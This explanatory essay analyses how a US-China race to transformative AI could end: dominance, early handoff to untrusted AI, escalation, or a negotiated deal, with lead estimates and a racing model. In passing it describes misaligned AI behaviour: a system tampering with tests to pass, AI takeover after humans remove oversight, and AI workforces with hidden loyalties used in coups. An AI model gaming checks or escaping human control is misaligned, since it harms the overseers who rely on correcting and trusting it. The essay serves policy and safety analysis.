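# How a US-China race to transformative AI could end, and whether a negotiated deal would be better

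## What would it mean to exit a US-China AI race?

The United States and China have the world's two strongest AI industries, and many officials and commentators describe the competition between them as a race. Some advocates in Washington want the US government to compete in it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to reach artificial general intelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, called the commission's evidence threadbare. Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo that urged the president to launch "moonshot" programmes, with the stated aim of beating China.

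A US-China AI race has to end at some point, and an exit is a way of ending it that leaves a settled relation between the two countries and their AI systems. Reaching transformative AI first is not yet an exit, because the other country is still there and may still be building its own.

### The terms of the debate

The racers hope to reach transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Machines that could run most factories and laboratories without human workers would qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, such as a single system that could replace both a tax lawyer and a software engineer. The two ideas overlap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett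 and Scher (2025) expect that AI better than people at most cognitive tasks would by itself match the Industrial Revolution in scale.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that could do in a week what would take the best human laboratory ten years. People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress is rapid and self-reinforcing because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For example, thousands of copies of an AI researcher might take six months to design their successor, which might then take only three months to design the next. People disagree about how fast progress would become and how soon a shortage of chips would slow it. This matters a great deal for the race because a lead (the time by which one country's best systems are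 ahead of the other's) of a given length would mean a larger gap in capability if both countries were progressing faster.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival. A country would have one if its AI could disable a rival's missiles and command networks before the rival could use them.

Two further terms describe risks from AI itself rather than from the rival country. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. A small example would be a system trained to write working software that learned to tamper with the tests instead. The larger worry is AI that nobody can control, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, lists as one of five huge problems that racing to superintelligence creates. A handoff is the point at which people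 give AI systems control that they can no longer check or take back. For example, a military would have made a handoff if it let an AI system run its weapons, and the factories that supply them, too fast for any officer to follow.

### How this race differs from a footrace

An AI race has no agreed finish line, and even definitions of AGI differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reserves the term for AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas, which is stricter than requiring it to do so in most. One country could therefore win under one definition years before the race ended under another. Experts in the discussion recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) thought benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to watch for particular capabilities,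 such as automating a large part of research and development or shaping military outcomes. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI), the models companies train with it, and the applications of those models. A country could train the best model and still be slower than its rival at getting it into factories or weapons. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead as an open research question, so a government might not know with confidence that it had won.

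If one country reaches AGI first, the other will keep working towards it, and the leader's monopoly will end when the rival succeeds. The leader must decide what to do about the rival before then, and the rival can anticipate that decision. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* raises the possibility that China would launch a pre-emptive strike if it believed the United States was about to develop AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage. The essay also distinguishes two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate, that the United States would end the race stronger than China and that it would end the race better off than under some other policy. The first can be true even if the second is false, because an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms while one of them gains relative power.

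### Gwern's challenge

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern stated the problem early and bluntly when he answered the Obsolete article on the forum LessWrong within days of the commission's report. (Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted most of the thread on November 25.) In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern granted the advocates nearly everything. Supposing the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, he asked, "Then what?" He thought such a lead highly plausible, partly because he doubted that China was racing at all.

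Gwern argued that once one country has shown that AGI is possible, others know it can be done and know more about how to do it. They can imitate or steal the first system, and they have strong reasons to hurry. An American lead would therefore be temporary, and Gwern asked what the United States would do with it. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, stopping short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could license the technology to Beijing to buy it off, or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. He also asked who the "you" in such plans was, since someone who favours a race can't be sure that a later government will carry out the exit he had in mind.

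Gwern anticipated the reply that the AGIs themselves would think of something. He called it unserious because if the leader is unwilling to execute any workable plan, a cleverer adviser can only recommend a plan that the leader won't execute. He draws a parallel with the Manhattan Project, which began as an effort to beat Hitler to the bomb. The work continued even after it became clear that Germany had no comparable project, and the American bomb guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once. Gwern thinks this could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy but was never going to happen.

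The challenge puts the burden on the advocates but does not show that they cannot meet it. It also depends on the assumption that a one-year lead will not grow, which many of them reject. If an intelligence explosion began during that year, the leader might gain options that are not on Gwern's list, including some that involve neither killing many people nor waiting for China to catch up.

Some advocates had described how the race would end. Barnett and Scher reconstruct this ending from accounts by the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. They call it a "US National Project", in which the American government races ahead and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They think the project would have to keep its lead, avoid war, avoid building misaligned systems, turn superior AI into a decisive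 advantage over other countries, and keep its own leaders from using that advantage to seize power at home. They judge the combination unacceptably dangerous. Their institute favours an international halt, so they are not neutral assessors, but their list is useful because it shows that a country could keep its lead and still fail at any of the other steps.

### Marsh's plans and exits

Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* is the most complete short statement of the exit problem. It appeared on December 9, 2025 on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, wrote as a guest. According to an opening note, his views are not necessarily those of the AI Futures Project, although most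 of its employees "tentatively agree with them".

Marsh sorts the ways of developing AGI into four plans, labelled A to D. Greenblatt (2025) had used the same letters two months earlier in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, and estimated how much time each plan would leave for making AI safe.

| Plan | Who steers development | What they do | Time for safety work, per Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
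| A | The US and China, by agreement | Slow down together and verify that neither trains models beyond the agreed limits | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, sabotage uncooperative projects, and spend the lead on alignment research done by AI | 1 to 3 years |
| C | Companies with some concern about alignment | Gather compute and power to get ahead, then use the time gained for safety | 2 to 9 months |
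| D | Companies, with an unconcerned one in front | Race to superintelligence while a handful of employees work on the risks | Little; a small team with limited compute |

Marsh ranks Plan A well above Plan B, and B above C and D. When he wrote, he thought C or D was the most likely and A the least likely. Greenblatt accepts that Plan A is the safest but concludes that most effort should go into C and D. They disagree about where work does the most good. Marsh hopes to shift the world from a bad plan to a better one, while Greenblatt would mainly improve the plans the world is likely to get.

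Marsh describes four exits from the race while arguing against Plan B, in which the US government has put national resources into racing China. The United States could build a decisive strategic advantage that stays under human control and impose its will on China and everyone else. It could instead hand control to superhuman AI systems earlier, before anyone can be sure they are aligned, which might make such an advantage much easier to get. China could realise that the United States was attempting one of these and escalate, risking a world war. Or the two countries could strike a deal later. Marsh expects a late deal to be harder to verify, because both countries would have spent years making chips in an adversarial environment, and harder to negotiate, because the stakes would be higher and reliable information scarcer.

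Marsh later considers the same situation from the position of the leading actor during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The leader can race to superintelligence and hand over trust to it, sabotage its rivals to gain time, or make a deal with them. Marsh calls the first two options terrible, because a handoff "probably leads to AI takeover", while sabotage gains much less time than a deal would and could plausibly start a world war. He therefore wants to keep a deal possible, and most of his policy advice follows from that aim. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, has since set out such a deal in detail. It recommends a course in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

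Marsh's two lists do not quite match. American dominance under human control is an exit on the first list, but none of the leader's three options leads to it. Marsh seems to assume that nobody reaches superintelligence in a race without trusting it blindly. Advocates of racing disagree, because they think a sufficient lead would give the leader time to make the system safe. Sabotage is one of the leader's options but not an exit, since a damaged rival can rebuild.

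Marsh also doesn't show that his four exits are the only ones. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which each country limits its AI development because it expects the other to attack any project that goes too far. They doubt this would be stable, but if it held, it would end the race without a victor or a treaty. The race might also lose its urgency if AI advanced slowly enough for both countries to adapt and neither could turn a lead into domination.

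### What the argument leaves to be tested

Marsh has a firm view of the problem, but his post only outlines it. He spends about a sentence on each exit, gives no probability for any of them, and describes his summaries as "quite minimal". His one figure seems to mean that Plan A carries at most half the existential risk of Plan B, but he gives no calculation for it.

The likelihood of each exit depends on facts that the post does not address, including the size of the American lead and what Beijing would know about it. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that the Chinese government does not seem to take superintelligence very seriously. If so, escalation is less likely for now, but so is a deal, because Washington would first have to convince Beijing of the danger and would lose a strategic advantage by doing so.

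Some exits may also be much worse than others. Marsh himself thinks the United States is more likely than China to use the resources of the far future wisely, and on that view a world under American direction is a much smaller loss than a world under misaligned AI. Someone in Beijing would see a smaller difference. If a US lead made American direction probable and misaligned AI very unlikely, racing could be a reasonable gamble for Washington, even though every exit is worse than a good agreement.

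A deal may have some of the same problems. Another of Marsh's readers noted that China, long the weaker nuclear power, believes the weaker side should be less transparent than the stronger, which is a bad sign for inspections. A third feared that Plan A would stifle the AI industry as regulation had stifled civilian nuclear power. Gwern's question also applies to the governments that sign. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, concede that it is "not a complete strategy", because two countries that have agreed to stop or slow down must still settle who eventually builds superintelligence and on what terms.

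## Could the leading country use its lead to dictate terms?

The first exit on Marsh's list is American dominance under human control. To achieve it, the United States must have better models than China and use them to automate AI research, so that its lead grows. It must turn the results into military or economic power, then either neutralise China's nuclear weapons or coerce China while it still has them. It must also stop the Chinese AI programme permanently, because a programme that restarted five years later would reopen the race.

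If each step in a five-step plan had an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole plan would work about one time in three. The real chances are unknown, and some probably rise and fall together, since an AI that could widen the lead very quickly would probably also be good at designing weapons. Advocates of dominance tend to think that success in automating research would lead to success in the other steps, while sceptics tend to think that nuclear weapons and permanent enforcement would remain hard problems however good the AI was.

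### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that the leading country could dictate terms in a 2024 essay on why the free world must prevail. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. If they worked on weapons, they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

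He believes the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. The United States would use its position to enforce safety rules on other countries, much as it once offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that joined a non-proliferation regime. It would also use part of its lead to work on safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

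In the same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more diplomatic version, which he called the "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

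Amodei still wants a large lead, but he has since put more weight on using it to slow down. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, he called for tighter chip controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and argued that R1 was what one should expect from a country catching up. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, so they should keep their lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding that nobody had a clear answer.

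The more of its lead a country uses to make its AI safe, the less it has left for dominating its rival. If the United States is six months ahead and spends six months making its systems safe, it will have no lead left for dominating China. With the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for, it could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also states that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* recounts. The benefits the plan lists are setting global standards and gaining economic and military strength. A country could have all of those without being able to give China orders, so supporting the plan doesn't necessarily mean supporting Marsh's first exit.

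In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy however large the lead, calling it a suicide race. He thinks both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it, which he expects to happen, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also thinks an American sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one. He would have each country set safety standards out of self-interest, allow any controllable "tool AI" that meets them, and hold back AGI until its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines must. His argument is a serious objection to the assumption that the winner stays in control. It has less force if control turns out to be easier than he expects, and Amodei's later interest in slowing down partly addresses it.

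### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from 3% to nine months, largely because they measure different things. The estimate closest to a lag between countries comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. After testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model to date and judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

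The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. This lag is between open and closed models, so it approximates the lag between countries only while China's best models are open and the best closed ones are American. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the figure would miss it. A strong American open model could also shrink the general gap between open and closed models without China having gained anything.

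Percentage gaps in performance are even harder to interpret because they don't measure time. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. If the best scores were rising by 12% a year, a 6% gap would be about six months, but if they were rising by 3% a year, it would be about two years. Scores also bunch together on a test where most good models get nearly full marks, even when the models differ a lot on harder work.

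By late November the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests that the gap could now reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, 28% lower. Some of the difference is due to a recent change in Artificial Analysis's methods.

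These figures can change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Cipher Brief's April opinion piece, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, put the American lead at only two to three months. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for released models, since both CAISI and Epoch AI compared a leading Chinese model with American ones. A race to dominance would depend on unreleased systems, which each government knows much less about.

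The American lead in compute may last longer. Qian argues that China's bottleneck is advanced chips and memory, and that it remains far behind in both. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power is of little use without chips. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result, while DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips. Compute would matter even more once AI was doing the research, because it would determine how many automated researchers a country could run.

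### What automated research does to a lead

A six-month lead is not worth much in most technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that when the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse planes, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had nothing like it. The essay argues that AI resembles stealth bombers unless progress becomes extremely fast.

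Suppose the United States builds an AI researcher that makes AI research five times faster, and China builds an equivalent six months later. In those six months, the United States makes 30 months of progress at the old pace, while China reaches the point where the United States started. The lead is still six months by the calendar, but it now represents 30 months of ordinary progress. If both countries then continue at five times the old pace, the gap stays the same. It grows only if the United States speeds up again before China does.

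The size of the speed-up is an assumption, and 2.5 years is far less than the technological gap in the Gulf War. AI would have to make military research and development 40 to 60 times faster for a six-month lead to equal 20 to 30 years of progress.

Theft would shrink the American advantage. If China steals the AI researcher two months after the United States builds it, and can run it equally well, China makes 4 × 5 = 20 months of progress by the end of the six months, which cuts the advantage from 30 months to 10. If China has fewer chips and the stolen system makes its research only three times faster, it makes 12 months of progress and the advantage is 18 months.

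Slow manufacturing has a similar effect. Suppose building and testing take up half the time needed to develop a weapon, and AI can't speed them up. If AI cuts the five months of research in a ten-month project to one, the project still takes six months.

| Assumptions | American advantage after six months, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| No theft, and AI speeds up all the work | 30 |
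| China steals the AI researcher after two months and runs it equally well | 10 |
| China steals it after two months but has fewer chips | 18 |
| No theft, but AI can't speed up half the work | 10 |
| China steals it after two months and runs it equally well, and AI can't speed up half the work | About 3 |

Manufacturing also delays when the leader can use its advantage. If new weapons take two years to design and build, China will have had its own AI researcher for 18 months by the time the first ones enter service.

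### Theft and fast followers

Aschenbrenner himself regards theft as a major weakness in the American position. He wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their most important algorithms. It might even steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If China were also less cautious, it could overtake the United States. He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down very soon.

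A company can also copy a rival's model less directly through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's outputs. The Korea Times reported that on September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has since strengthened its defences and that DeepSeek is having to deal with them. If distillation explains much of China's recent progress, better defences could widen the gap without any American breakthrough.

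China would also have many chances to catch up. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese ones in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Qian gives reasons to doubt that numbers alone will close the gap. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese labs struggle to attract researchers from the United States because they offer much lower pay and less compute. Even so, a country trying to shut down Chinese AI would have to deal with all of these companies.

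### Turning research into power

A superintelligence could design a better drone in an afternoon, but building the factory to produce it would take longer. The political scientist James Fearon stresses this delay in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A new weapon requires production lines, training and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't share all they know. Fearon suspects that the country that best used AI to reorganise its arms industry would gain the greatest military benefit, and that how well a country does this depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

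China might do well on that test. The Cipher Brief notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Qian's argument that electricity can't make up for missing chips applies much less to mass-producing drones and missiles than to training frontier models. China could therefore have more weapons even if the United States had better designs.

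Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics and automate the factories. That would remove much of the delay, although existing factories would have to build the first robots. Hacking is quicker because it needs little new hardware, and he thinks superhuman hackers might be able to shut down the armed forces of a country that lacks superintelligence. Fearon agrees that if one side could disable the other's command systems while removing every intruder from its own, its conventional forces would gain a great deal, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic. He guesses that without such an attack, better sensors and targeting would favour the defender, since an invading army has to cross open ground, where it is exposed.

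### China's nuclear weapons

Even overwhelming conventional strength might not allow the United States to dictate terms to a nuclear power. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. If AGI made the American economy many times larger, North Korea's ability to retaliate would not change.

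AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed almost every Chinese weapon or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable.

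The country under threat could make its nuclear forces harder to disable. It could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide weapons on the seabed or inside its adversary's territory. China could even move missile submarines into Qinghai Lake, out of reach of American anti-submarine forces. A threatened country could also isolate its command systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and codes printed on paper. If a cyberattack got through, the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by bombing the country or overthrowing its government.

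Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be no easier to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably and fly among decoys, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. An undersea drone could carry one into a port, or smugglers could bring one in along with the huge quantities of drugs they already move across borders. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

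This is strong evidence against a quick and confident American victory, but it doesn't prove that dominance is impossible. Many of the countermeasures take time, and China might not know that it needed them. Slow production would delay China's decoys as well as America's drones. But China has the easier task, because a few surviving warheads could destroy American cities, while the United States would have to find nearly all of them. Fearon also sets aside some extreme possibilities, such as a superintelligence that could brainwash or blackmail China's leaders. He suggests no countermeasure for that case, and doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

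The United States could instead leave China's arsenal alone and apply pressure. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Beijing would probably care a great deal about a demand to give up advanced AI permanently, especially if it expected to be at Washington's mercy afterwards.

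Amodei's plan would make it easier for Beijing to give in, because China would receive the benefits of AI in exchange. The offer might work if AI had already made the coalition's members much richer and healthier. But China would have to trust Washington to keep its word after giving up the programme that might have allowed it to retaliate. Pressure on this scale could also provoke China to attack before the United States had secured its advantage.

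### Stopping the Chinese programme for good

If China did give in, the United States would have to make sure that China stayed out of the race. Marsh thinks American intelligence could already locate a high proportion of the world's compute, because data centres are large and run hot. But the United States would also need to know where new chips went and which models they were training, and it would have to keep checking for decades, through many changes of president. This would require much of the same inspection machinery as a treaty, but without China's consent. The United States would also have to stop other countries, including some of its own allies, from building what it had forbidden China to build.

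*Please don't win the AI race* opens with a fictional warning. In the story, American leaders conclude that the country can be safe only if they give China an ultimatum to halt its AI development at once or face a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Congress gradually accepts that nuclear war is the lesser risk. The story suggests one answer to Gwern's "Then what?", which is that a winner that refused to share its technology or tolerate a Chinese equivalent would have few options other than force.

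The United States could also let China develop AI and try to stay ahead permanently. That would avoid the ultimatum and most of the inspections, but the race would continue. The United States could never give up much of its lead to work on safety, because its security would depend on keeping that lead.

### Who would hold power at home?

Dominance over China could make the American government dangerous to its own citizens. Marsh argues that a national race concentrates power because leaders can claim both that they need exclusive access to the best models for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow the country down. Both claims might be partly true, which would make them hard for Congress or the courts to resist.

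Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI could remove that safeguard. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. The loyalty might be hidden, and the workforce might control robots and drones. A government that meant to impose terms on China would want fast, obedient military AI developed in secret, so it would be building many of the tools needed for such a coup.

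Aschenbrenner describes the same danger in a dictatorship, where one leader could control a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force and never again fear a rebellion. He trusts American institutions to prevent this at home. Marsh also thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups, but he worries more about the heads of AI companies acting in secret. He recommends a joint committee of Congress with access to classified information, partly because a group with varied views would be harder to capture. The committee would help only if the people running the race let it see what they were doing.

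Advocates of dominance reply that the alternative may be Chinese dominance, which would be worse. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Aschenbrenner points to China's mass detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong, and fears that superintelligence would make the Communist Party's rule permanent. Democracies also do terrible things, but he thinks they are better at discovering and correcting their mistakes. One reader of Tegmark's essay thought this was his real disagreement with Amodei. Someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control has a reason to race even if racing is dangerous.

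The reply is persuasive if one of the two countries will dominate the other and American democracy would survive an American victory. *China won't win the AI race* questions the assumption that dominance by another power would leave the world less authoritarian, and says that most people who discuss decisive strategic advantage rely on intuition. Possibly neither country will be able to dominate the other. If Fearon is right, each country's nuclear weapons would protect it from the other's superintelligence, and Washington would have much less reason to seek dominance in self-defence. If Aschenbrenner is right, the fear of Chinese dominance is reasonable, but whoever controlled the winning American system would have power that courts and elections could not easily check.

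## Why might a racing government hand control to AI systems it cannot trust?

Every plan for American dominance assumes that the AI systems that won the race would obey the people who built them. In Marsh's second exit, an early handoff, nobody can be sure of that. A government could hand over control gradually, removing one human check after another to avoid falling behind, without ever deciding to make a handoff.

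### How human checks slow a race

People can oversee an AI system by reading its code before running it, approving each new training run, or confirming a target before a weapon fires. If an AI system takes a week over a research project and people take another week to check the result, dropping the check makes the project twice as fast, cutting it from 14 days to 7. If a better system does its part in one day, dropping the check makes the project eight times as fast, cutting it from eight days to one. The reward for removing people grows as AI improves, while the reviewers understand less and less of what they are checking.

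Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) put rough numbers on this change in *AI 2027*. In June 2027 of their scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, runs 250,000 copies of an AI researcher, but its research would still slow by half without people. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a better system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and the staff can barely follow the work. If the company paused the copies for a one-day meeting about whether to continue, each would lose the equivalent of about 50 days of human thinking. The actual loss would be smaller if the copies spent much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, and the scenario treats compute as the main bottleneck.

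A government can see what it loses by being cautious more easily than what it gains. It can estimate how soon its rival will catch up, but it may have only ambiguous evidence that its own systems are misaligned. Caution also protects it only from its own systems. If Washington expects Beijing to hand over control to AI within months, running the American project carefully still leaves both countries exposed to a careless Chinese one.

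Armed forces would face the same pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Officials faced with huge amounts of AI-generated data might rely on an AI system's judgement without recognising its limits. Several countries have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, because the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions and a weaker state losing ground might find the idea attractive.

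An early handoff could also help a government reach the first exit sooner, as Marsh suggests, because systems that never wait for approval could design weapons, direct factories and plan operations faster than a rival whose officials still sign off on each step. But if the systems were misaligned, they would hold the advantage instead of the government. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces must accept that it could also defeat the armed forces of the state that built it. They also argue that superintelligence would give a state such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when the state would be most likely to lose control of it. Someone who expects gradual progress can reject that argument, but then has less reason to expect a decisive advantage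 from winning the race.

### A model of cutting corners

The standard model of this trade-off comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions lowers it. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

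A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, shows how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, abandoning all precautions could help a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

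Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second team. Safety is capped at 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
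| Only its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

The first formula comes from balancing what a team gains by cutting safety against what it loses. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*).

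To illustrate the third formula, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both teams know this, and *e* = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.4, the other team could win by cutting its own safety below 0.1, and it would rather take that slim chance of success than lose.

If *e* is 0.5 instead, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, giving it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, there is a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth 0.5 to the second team. Both options are worth 0.3 on average, so the second team has no reason to lower its safety.

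Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, lowering enmity or making skill matter more always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

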